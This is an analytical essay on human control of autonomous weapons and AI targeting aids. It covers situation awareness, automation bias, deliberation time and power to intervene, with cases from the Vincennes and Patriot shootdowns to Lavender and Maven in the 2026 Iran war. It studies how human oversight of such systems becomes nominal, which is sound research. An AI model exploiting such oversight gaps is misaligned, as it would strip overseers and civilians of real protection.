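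Suppose a commander is watching a roof through a camera. At the first level, she sees three men carrying a long metal tube. At the second, she realises they are fitting a chimney. At the third, she expects children to join them when the school next door closes at one. Someone can do well at one level and badly at the next. Endsley notes that a novice may see as much as an expert and still not understand the situation.

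Understanding of a system carries over from one use to the next, whereas awareness applies to a particular place and time. The two partly overlap, because the machine's current state is part of the situation. *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk Endsley gave to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000, mentions an Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. Its crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. A pilot could understand both settings and still be wrong about which one is active.

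Amoroso and Tamburrini use the term more broadly. They say that to achieve situational awareness, operators need understandable information about how the machine processes data. This information mainly helps an operator understand the system, and she could have all of it without knowing that the school has closed early.

Some psychologists doubted whether the concept was useful. Richard Pew, in another chapter of Gilson and colleagues, reports that a colleague compared it to the emperor's new clothes, suggesting that perhaps there is no general ability called situation awareness and designers just want good performance. Explanations based on the concept also risk being circular, because a pilot's lack of awareness can't explain his crash if the crash is the only evidence for it. Endsley counted poor awareness as a major cause in 88 per cent of the airline accidents involving human error that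 she reviewed, but an investigator who knows how a flight ended can nearly always find something the crew missed. Experimenters can avoid the problem by pausing a simulation, asking people what is going on, and comparing their answers with the simulator's record.

### What the law requires people to judge

Humanitarian law requires awareness most directly through the duty of precaution. People who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must call off the attack if they expect excessive harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend it if the target turns out not to be military. Boulanin and colleagues point out that many of the relevant facts change. A house is a lawful target while enemy soldiers are using it, and may stop being one when they leave. A warship or an incoming missile is military by its nature, so a commander's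 belief that it is military is much less likely to become outdated.

These duties concern a particular attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon may not know the target, time or place in advance. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search a valley for truck-mounted rocket launchers. She knows what kind of object it will attack, but not whether the first launcher it finds will be in an empty orchard or beside a clinic. She could estimate the average civilian harm to expect across the valley, but that average might be acceptable even though a strike beside the clinic would not be.

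Lawyers also disagree about when such an attack begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins when a person activates the weapon, because anyone in the area who fits the target description is in danger from then on. On their view, the commander's assessment has to cover everything that may happen until the weapon stops, whereas on the other view each selection begins a new attack, possibly without anybody noticing. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that a person has to supervise the weapon in all but the most static and predictable surroundings, because otherwise the assumptions behind the attack may stop being true without her knowing.

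### How quickly a picture goes out of date

Suppose the commander begins with perfect awareness and knows about every civilian in the search area. After that, civilians she did not foresee arrive at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of arrivals is *r* × area × time. If they arrive independently of one another and the rate is the same everywhere and at all times, the chance of at least one arrival is

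P = 1 − exp(−*r* × area × time).

For a very quiet district, an invented figure of *r* = 0.02 means one unforeseen arrival per square kilometre every fifty hours.

| Search area | Duration | Expected arrivals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km² | 30 minutes | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 5 km² | 6 hours | 0.6 | 45.1% |
| 50 km² | 30 minutes | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 50 km² | 6 hours | 6 | 99.8% |

The commander can reasonably rely on what she knew at the start of the small, short search, but in the large, long one her picture is almost certainly wrong somewhere. With 50 square kilometres to search, there is an even chance that it is out of date after about 42 minutes. She could reduce the risk by limiting the area or the duration, or by continuing to look. To keep the chance of an unnoticed arrival since her last look at about 5 per cent, she would have to check all 50 square kilometres every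 three minutes.

The assumptions understate the danger in some ways. People often travel in groups, so one arrival may be a family of six. The rate would also rise sharply on a market day, or after a first strike, when neighbours run to help the wounded. But a farmer who enters the far end of the valley is in little danger if the weapon strikes ten kilometres away. The formula gives only the chance that the commander's knowledge has become incomplete, and she would need to know much more to work out the chance that somebody dies as a result.

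### People who watch instead of acting

It is hard to keep monitoring a situation. Endsley suspected in the 1980s that automation would make awareness both more important and harder to maintain, because people who stop working with information may stop following it.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task in which people could get help from an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. The experimenters varied how much control people had, from working without help to leaving the decisions entirely to the program. Between these extremes, the program made suggestions, acted only with people's consent, or acted unless they vetoed its choice, much as in Sharkey's scale for weapons. Then the program failed and people had to carry on without it. Low awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure, and people's level of control strongly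 affected how much awareness they lost.

Automation mainly reduced the second level of awareness, so people still noticed the basic facts but understood less well what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route must work out how a traffic report affects it, while someone watching a program choose can read the same report without drawing any conclusion. If this is right, giving a weapon's supervisor the same screen as a gunner would not give her the same awareness. But the experiment tested navigation and measured how long people took to decide, so it can't show how often a supervisor would let a bad strike go ahead.

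*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which thirty people performed a simulated control task. Endsley and her colleague Kaber varied how monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out were divided between person and computer. As long as nothing went wrong, people did best when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, having been excluded from carrying out the actions made it harder for them to recover. In her 2000 talk, Endsley said that people in experiments with levels of automation recovered most slowly after queuing up tasks in advance for the computer to execute. Commanders use autonomous weapons in an uncomfortably similar way, since they decide beforehand and the machine acts later.

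Yet people in the 1999 experiment had a lower workload and higher awareness when the computer selected the option. Perhaps not having to choose left them more attention for the situation. So handing a decision to a machine doesn't always make a person less aware of what is happening.

Later research has only partly settled the matter. In 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, by Manzey and colleagues, found only a few systematic studies of how the degree of automation affects people, with somewhat mixed results. Two years later, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but reduced awareness and made people do worse after a failure. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. But Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among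 licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator.

Perhaps experienced professionals can stay aware of what a plant is doing while a machine does much of the work. Soldiers may be similarly well trained, but they may also have to watch a system for very long periods when nothing happens. Boulanin and colleagues describe two incidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air-defence system fired on friendly forces, and attribute them to operators' failure to regain awareness in time. The commander in charge asked how anyone could establish vigilance after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

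### The USS Vincennes

People can also lose track of a situation while they are fully alert. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had tracked it correctly. The US Navy's investigation later found from the ship's recorded data that the airliner had been climbing the whole time along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code.

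In her chapter in Gilson and colleagues, Endsley blames confusing identification signals and a lack of direct information about changes in altitude. The crew had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. She argues that the error was in the crew's awareness of the situation rather than in their decision about what to do. Firing would have been an understandable response if a hostile fighter had been approaching and had ignored repeated warnings.

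Boulanin and colleagues instead treat the case as under-trust, in which operators rely too little on a system and ignore relevant information from it. This would mean the crew needed more confidence in Aegis, whereas Endsley's account implies they needed a display that showed at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing. The accounts overlap a little, because Boulanin and colleagues include confusing interfaces among the causes of under-trust. But Endsley's explanation fits better, because the crew seem to have misread what Aegis showed. Under-trust would require them to have noticed that it showed a climbing airliner and discounted that information.

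Lloyd Hitchcock, writing in the same volume as Endsley, argued that a faulty picture of a situation causes far more trouble than no picture at all. The *Vincennes* case supports this. The crew believed it had already identified the aircraft. If it had known that it could not, it would have had a reason to check again.

The case is also a problem for any criterion that requires only that people have adequate information. The information on the ship was adequate, but it did not make the people who had to decide aware of the situation, and more data on the same screens might have made things worse.

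### When the system supplies the overseer's picture

The radar on the *Vincennes* could track an airliner much better than a sailor with binoculars could. An overseer who relies on such a system for her picture of the situation may miss whatever it misses. If she relies on her own observation instead, she knows less about the situation than the system records, even though she is supposed to correct it.

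An overseer who relies on the system for information can sometimes still catch its mistakes. If it sends her video, she may notice that the men it has marked as a mortar team are fitting a chimney. She couldn't notice this from symbols on a map, which would show only the system's mistaken label. Even video helps only with things the camera was pointing at. If the system overlooks a family behind a wall, the overseer sees what looks like an empty yard and can't tell that people are there.

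Amoroso and Tamburrini would let a program select targets, subject to human approval, in certain structured settings. As a safeguard, a person would have to confirm that no civilians are present. If she does so through the weapon's own camera, she mostly confirms that the camera has not detected anyone.

The 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, which killed 159 people, shows how convincing a system's display can be. According to Endsley, the experienced crew of the Boeing 757 wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on their chart. They typed R into the flight computer, but its database used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left, away from Cali, and the crew took over a minute to notice. They then spent several minutes working out what had happened and turned back towards their course while still descending. They knew their altitude, but Endsley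 found no sign that they knew how close the mountains were. The display showed the route they had entered as a neat line, but it did not show terrain.

One remedy is an independent source of information, and the Cali crew had one in their paper charts. However, the charts and the computer used different names for some of the same points, so comparing them was slow and prone to error. Endsley said that people under time pressure are likely to ignore a separate source like this. The aircraft also had an alarm that warned of nearby ground whatever route the crew had entered, but it sounded too late.

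Endsley recommended putting all the information into an integrated display. Pilots would be more likely to use it, but they would also depend on it more. Perhaps the best compromise is one display that draws on separate sensors and makes any disagreement between them obvious.

An independent source can be valuable even if it is less accurate than the system. Suppose a weapon's sensors are wrong about whether civilians are present in 5 cases out of 100, and a human observer is wrong in 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1 case. But they will disagree in 23 cases, and the sensors will be right in 19 of these. A commander who always believed the observer would therefore be wrong more often than one who always believed the sensors.

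But she need not decide which of them is right, because she could hold fire whenever they disagree. At most 1 case out of 100 would then end in an attack based on a shared mistake, but she would hold fire in 23, often needlessly. A second source is therefore most useful when there is a safe option in case of doubt. A commander hunting for trucks in a valley can usually wait, but a ship's crew cannot when a missile is coming towards them.

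The observer's errors must also be unrelated to the system's, which is difficult to arrange. If smoke causes four of the system's five errors and misleads the observer in the same cases, both will be wrong in at least 4 cases out of 100, and the observer adds very little. A second drone with the same camera and software might add even less. External surveillance systems are better, and Boulanin and colleagues report that some armies already use them, rather than the weapon's own sensors, to supervise some loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike.

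If the machine has better information, why does the person's awareness matter? Some of the experts whom Boulanin and colleagues consulted thought that a sufficiently sophisticated weapon would need less human control during an attack. Others replied that the law requires people to make judgements about context and value, however good the technology is. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues also illustrated the limits of machine understanding with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank. Software could detect the smiles but could not work out why people were smiling. This example is now outdated, since current AI models can often explain jokes in pictures.

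A person can't assume that she understands a scene better than the system does. She may, however, have information that the system lacks. For example, a village elder may have phoned to say that a funeral procession will use the road at noon, which no sensor above the road could detect at eleven. Without such information, her awareness may add little to the information the system already has, even if she is alert and conscientious.

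How much awareness an operator can keep depends on the way the system exceeds her abilities. Opacity reduces her awareness least, because she can see that a street is full of people without knowing how the weapon works, though she may not know whether the weapon has detected them too. If the system is too fast for her, she has to check the situation in advance. A ship's crew can check that no airliners are nearby before switching on the guns, and this will remain true for a few minutes, though probably not for a whole day.

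Endsley's distinction between local and global awareness is useful when a person has many decisions to make. Local awareness serves one goal, such as following a route, while global awareness covers all of a person's goals and lets her judge which should come first. An officer who has 720 proposed strikes to review in a shift can't know what is happening around each target. She can still know that a curfew ended at six and that the streets are filling up, which is a good reason to stop approving any strikes in the town.

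If the system is also more competent than she is, she may see the same things but not recognise which of them matter, like the club player watching a chess program.

A system that changes can lead its operator to attend to the wrong things. In Endsley's account, awareness covers only the part of the surroundings that is relevant to the task, so a person needs to know roughly what is relevant before she starts looking. Suppose a weapon that used to attack only trucks starts responding to tractors as well after a period of learning. An operator who carefully watches the road for civilian trucks may have a clear view of the fields beside it but never think to check them for tractors.

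## Time to deliberate

An operator who looks in the right place at the right moment still has to think about what she sees. ICRAC therefore included enough time for deliberation among its conditions. In 2012, Peter Asaro similarly demanded that anyone who verifies targets have time to deliberate, along with training and information. Devitt (2023) quotes him at the start of her argument in *Meaningful Human Command*.

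"Enough time" can mean the time available before a decision comes too late, for instance because a missile has hit the ship, or the time a person actually uses to decide, which may be far less. She also needs information to reason about. An officer who has half an hour and spends all of it looking at a red square labelled "hostile", with no other information, has nothing left to consider after a few seconds.

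### Fast and slow judgement

Sharkey, who wrote ICRAC's guidelines, bases the condition on a theory of reasoning popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People use fast, automatic processes to ride a bicycle or play tennis, and slow, deliberative ones to make a diplomatic decision. The automatic processes start first. A person can override them, but doing so takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts the effort.

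Sharkey lists four properties of automatic reasoning that make it dangerous in targeting. People reasoning this way settle ambiguous cases immediately and suppress doubt. They invent causes and intentions, and may, for example, believe that people loading muckrakes onto a truck are loading rifles. They are biased towards believing suggestions, including a computer's. They also build a story from the evidence at hand without considering what is missing.

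On Sharkey's account, having time does not guarantee that people will deliberate. He concludes that a short time to veto a program's choice leaves no room for doubt, but he also rejects human approval of a target the program has selected, even without a deadline. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who worked this way became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. He warns that even a list of options can mislead if the program ranks it, because people tend to accept the top one.

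The psychology is more controversial than the guidelines suggest. Devitt notes that the brain may not divide neatly into two systems, and that the division may leave out emotion and motivation. In *Fast Logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) asked people to answer reasoning problems immediately, then again after time to think. Most people whose final answer was right had given it the first time. Experienced people can also make good decisions quickly. The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders often recognise a type of situation and act without comparing options.

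Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on when to trust such quick judgements. The situation must offer regular cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them from feedback. A sailor who has practised against hundreds of simulated missiles may meet both conditions. An officer who approves strikes on houses probably doesn't, because unlike a fire commander, who sees whether the fire goes out, she may never learn who was inside.

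Sharkey's conclusion can hold without the two systems. Some judgements take time because they involve several steps, however the brain carries them out. Before deciding whether a strike on a workshop would cause excessive harm, someone has to find out who lives upstairs, when they are at home, and how much the workshop matters to the enemy. This may mean comparing two satellite photographs or waiting for an analyst to call back. Training can speed up a rehearsed response, but it can't shorten the wait for information from the analyst.

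### A thousand recommendations a day

If a program makes *N* recommendations a day and a reviewer spends *t* hours on each, reviewing them all takes *N* × *t* person-hours, or *N* × *t* / 8 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The table shows the result for 1,000 recommendations.

| Time per recommendation | Person-hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33.3 | 5 |
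| 10 minutes | 166.7 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 |

At 20 seconds each, one person working without breaks could approve all 1,000 recommendations in under six hours, if each needed only one reviewer.

Sixty-three trained reviewers would be a lot for a small army but not for a large one. As of May 2025, over 20,000 American military personnel were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. When a large army gives each recommendation 20 seconds, that is probably a choice about staffing or pace, not a physical limit.

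A faster plan is for reviewers to look at every recommendation for 20 seconds and spend half an hour on only the doubtful ones. If they study 50 of the 1,000, the total is about 31 person-hours, which four people could manage. But suppose 50 of the recommendations are mistaken, and reviewers can't tell these from the rest at a glance. They will then study two or three of the mistakes on average, and the other 47 or 48 will go through. The plan is a safe way to save time only if mistakes tend to look odd at first sight.

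### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers may also accept a wrong recommendation even when they have time to check it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that this over-reliance, rather than the technology itself, is the main risk of military AI.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a survey experiment on reliance in 2024. About 9,000 people in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft they saw belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They did so in 23 per cent of those rounds.

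A little knowledge of AI seemed to make people more willing to follow its advice. According to the researchers' model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had identified none.

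These figures measure reliance more than bias, because they include changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as from right to wrong. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase was due to time pressure. People also defer to human advisers, and they followed the human analyst more often than the AI when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained.

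In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) varied how many seconds people had to consider an AI's predictions of students' results. With more time, people were less likely to accept wrong predictions.

But a later experiment suggests that minutes may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others.

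The participants had over 12 minutes per case, far longer than anyone had in the aircraft experiment. Their results show that bad advice can make trained people perform worse even when they have several minutes to think. The trial was small and did not vary the time, so it can't show whether an hour per case would have protected the participants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also conclude that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and they recommend changes to training, design and organisational processes.

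### The Patriot shootdowns

Soldiers operating an air-defence system may have no more than a minute to decide whether to fire. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. According to the board of inquiry's findings, published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004, the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. On the screen it appeared to be coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly forces, probably because of a fault.

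The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The system's criteria for identifying a missile were broad because they covered types from all over the world rather than the specific threat from Iraq. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

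So waiting might have saved the aircraft by providing new evidence. More time to think about the same symbol would probably have helped much less. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and had no way of knowing that better evidence was coming.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

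The board also noted that Patriot units had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If every flight had passed within range and the system had mistaken one in 4,500 for a missile, there would have been about as many false alarms as real attacks. Many flights did not come near a battery, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but friendly aircraft were still far more common than missiles. Crews could have learned this before the war, and it would have given them a reason to doubt an alarm without using any of the minute they had to decide.

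*Meaning-less Human Control* argues that air-defence systems have made a reduced role for operators seem normal and appropriate while diplomats are still debating what that role should be. A reduced role may be unavoidable when a missile is seconds away, but it is harder to justify when reviewers could take longer.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published the journalist Yuval Abraham's article *"Lavender"*, which reported that the Israeli military had used a program of that name to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to the officers, the check was often mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew that the program was wrong about one person in ten.

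The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own directives. It did not say in this reply how long analysts spend on these examinations. The figure of 20 seconds therefore remains a claim by unnamed officers, and does not show how long reviews took across the whole military.

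If the officers' account is accurate, the reviewers lacked both time and evidence. A reviewer who checks only whether the target is a man can catch a mistake only if the program has marked a woman, even if he has ten minutes for the check. To catch other mistakes, he would need to examine why the program had marked the target and whether other intelligence supported its conclusion. Abraham's sources also said that the army often attacked these men at home at night. No incoming missile imposed a deadline, so the military could have allowed more time.

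### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began a war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Maven, and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told him that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

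Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. It combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets, and people decide what to attack. The *Washington Post* reported, according to The Decoder, that it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released its report on the strike, and officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. Most accounts of the causes therefore come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and other news organisations.

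The Americans had identified the site as military years earlier. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances that separated the school from the military compound, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main target database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

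Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual procedure for a target of this kind. Analysts choose it in advance, military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers check the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. Albergotti's sources blamed people for the error and thought an internet search could have prevented it.

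The officials who spoke to Bloomberg put more emphasis on hurry and reliance on AI. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, they said that Maven had helped staff cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that the scale and speed of the campaign left people less time to finalise targets. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. None of the Pentagon's specialists in reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added tools to Maven to look for such deficiencies.

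These accounts are compatible. Some people failed to update the database, and others seem to have relied on the software to flag that it was out of date. This was a form of automation bias even if Maven never recommended the school, because staff treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound.

An hour with the 2019 note or an old photograph might have saved the school, as might a few minutes of searching the internet, but another hour with the existing file probably would not have. The shortage of time still mattered, because people in a hurry are less likely to look for information they haven't been given.

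Reviewers also need to learn from such mistakes. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reported in July that commanders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although those findings might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Restricting the findings deprived other reviewers of the feedback they need to make good judgements quickly.

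### Deliberating beforehand

If people can't deliberate during an attack, they might do so beforehand. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. The directive would govern an autonomous system when people can't intervene. Devitt argues that a military which considers a particular weapon justified should have to prepare such a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is acceptable.

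The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would run the system through simulated missions at a speed that people can follow. They would slow the simulation down for a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds, so that they could work through each decision, and speed it up for an underwater vehicle that does little for weeks. They would then write down which missions the directive authorises, the conditions in which the system may operate, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that rescue miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

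Deciding in advance seems a good way to deal with speed when people can foresee the relevant situations and the machine can recognise them. A ship's crew can decide at leisure what its guns should do about a missile over open water. The crew can also decide what the guns should do if an airliner appears, but how well that instruction works depends on how well the system can tell an airliner from a missile.

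Devitt admits that the medical precedent is less encouraging. There is a good deal of evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss. She replies that autonomous systems, unlike patients, can't change their minds, and that people can limit what the systems do. Her reply addresses only part of the problem, because the battlefield can still change. She also accepts that a commander who lacks the relevant facts about a future deployment cannot truly agree to it, just as a patient given misleading information cannot consent to a treatment.

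*Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) makes a related objection to a Dutch proposal that commanders exercise control while planning an attack. It argues that this can work for targets that planners know about in advance and can map with reasonable certainty, but works badly for targets that appear during a mission, or for a weapon that circles an area searching for targets. The conditions that justified activating the weapon may no longer hold, and although the state still has a duty to protect civilians, nobody is in a position to carry it out.

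Wood nevertheless argues that militaries can permissibly use some weapons without human input or oversight at the time of the attack. His view is plausible for a torpedo that hunts warships in an area without other shipping, but much less plausible for a weapon that hunts trucks in a valley where farmers drive the same model.

Minab shows that even a known, fixed target can be a problem. A target list is a record of earlier deliberation, like an advance directive. Analysts chose the site, lawyers could scrutinise the list, and there were years to correct it. But the site was still judged to be military after the facts supporting that judgement had changed. An advance directive should therefore list the facts it depends on, who must recheck them, and when it expires. The final check has to happen shortly before the attack, so some time will still be needed then.

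### When more time helps

When a system is too fast, people can do some of their deliberating earlier, but they then have to rely on facts that may change. When it makes too many decisions, they can hire more reviewers or accept fewer recommendations. More time is most likely to solve the problem in the second case, provided the reviewers can check each recommendation properly when they have enough time.

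A reviewer can deliberate usefully even when the program is opaque, because she can investigate the target instead. She may never learn why the program chose a building, but with an hour and some recent photographs she can find out that it is a school. But if the system keeps changing, her earlier deliberation becomes less reliable. A directive that a team tested on last month's software may not describe what this month's version will do.

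More time helps least when a decision is beyond the person's competence. A grandmaster with five minutes for a whole game will usually beat a club player who has two hours. The club player can use the extra time to examine more moves, but he has to evaluate the positions they lead to with the same limited understanding.

An exception is a hard problem that breaks down into steps the person can check. If a chess program gives up its queen to force checkmate in six moves, a player may need an hour to work through the replies, but he can confirm that the sacrifice is sound. If the program gives up the queen for a slight advantage that will matter forty moves later, he may have no such sequence to check.

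A commander could be in the same position when considering a plan to destroy a bridge so that the enemy abandons a town. In a week she can find out who uses the bridge, when it is empty, and how ambulances would cross the river without it, which is a good reason to give her the week. But if she lacks the skill to judge whether the enemy will withdraw, she may learn all this and still be unable to tell whether the plan is any good.

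## The ability to intervene, and knowing when to use it

Most proposals for human control give someone the power to intervene, whether by aborting an attack, overriding a machine's choice or switching the machine off. A commander can use this power to reject a plan without being able to tell whether the plan will work. But to use it well, a person needs a physical means of stopping the system, the authority to stop it, and enough information to judge when to do so.

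Suppose a sergeant supervises a drone that circles a town and attacks vehicles matching a description. She has a button that recalls it. If the enemy jams the radio link, the button does nothing, and she lacks the means to intervene. If only a colonel may order a recall, and the colonel is asleep, she lacks the authority. If she has both the means and the authority, but her screen shows only a moving dot, she has no grounds for pressing the button at one moment rather than another.

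An inspector can check whether an operator has the means and authority to intervene by testing the controls and reading the orders, which may be why official rules often concentrate on these two conditions. The US directive on autonomous weapons, which Wood (2026) quotes, requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions", although it also requires systems that those operators can readily understand. The deactivation clause in the UN expert group's draft covered only the means.

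Having grounds to intervene is an epistemic condition because the sergeant needs good reason to think that continuing would be worse than stopping. She therefore has to understand the drone, know what is happening in the town and have time to think. She must also be able to tell the drone's mistakes from its correct choices at least some of the time.

Wood doubts that control requires any power to intervene. He imagines an office thermostat that senses how warm he feels and adjusts the heating to suit him. He can change its settings only early in the morning. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, even though a colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous is coming to visit. Wood argues that he controlled the thermostat all along and simply forgot to plan for his colleague. This is convincing because he knew about the visit and knows what a thermostat can do.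 If the colleague had turned up unannounced at noon, Wood would have had a very good reason to change the setting but no way to do it. A power to intervene matters most when something may happen that a person could not have foreseen but would notice.

### Nominal control and the moral crumple zone

The sergeant with a working button and a dot on her screen has what diplomats call nominal human control. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe this as an illusion of control, in which people are there mainly to satisfy a policy but lack the time, understanding or ability to influence the system in an informed way. They also report six dimensions of control that a NATO team developed, two of which, freedom of choice and the ability to change the system's behaviour, correspond roughly to authority and means. The other four are time,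 understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. These affect whether a person has grounds to act, so a system could do well on the first two dimensions and still leave its operator with nominal control.

Such an operator may still take the blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for an accident she had limited control over, and this protects the technology's reputation. The system's design and regulation can put the nearest operator in this position even if nobody intends it, so Elish means more than ordinary scapegoating.

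One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

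Elish writes that the operators lacked sufficient information or authority to correct the problem. But they were able to override the safety system by hand, so they seem to have lacked mainly information. A journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had not intervened. If he was right, taking away their power to intervene would have prevented the meltdown. A gauge showing the water level might also have prevented it, and would have left them able to act whenever the automatic system was wrong.

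In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, the pilots had to take control when ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of them raised the nose until the wings lost lift, a condition called a stall. The nose eventually pointed so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed.

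Elish thinks the pilots had enough information to recover but were badly prepared to use it, partly because the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. She also describes a gap in the rules. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover itself leads to a crash, officially only the pilot can have failed.

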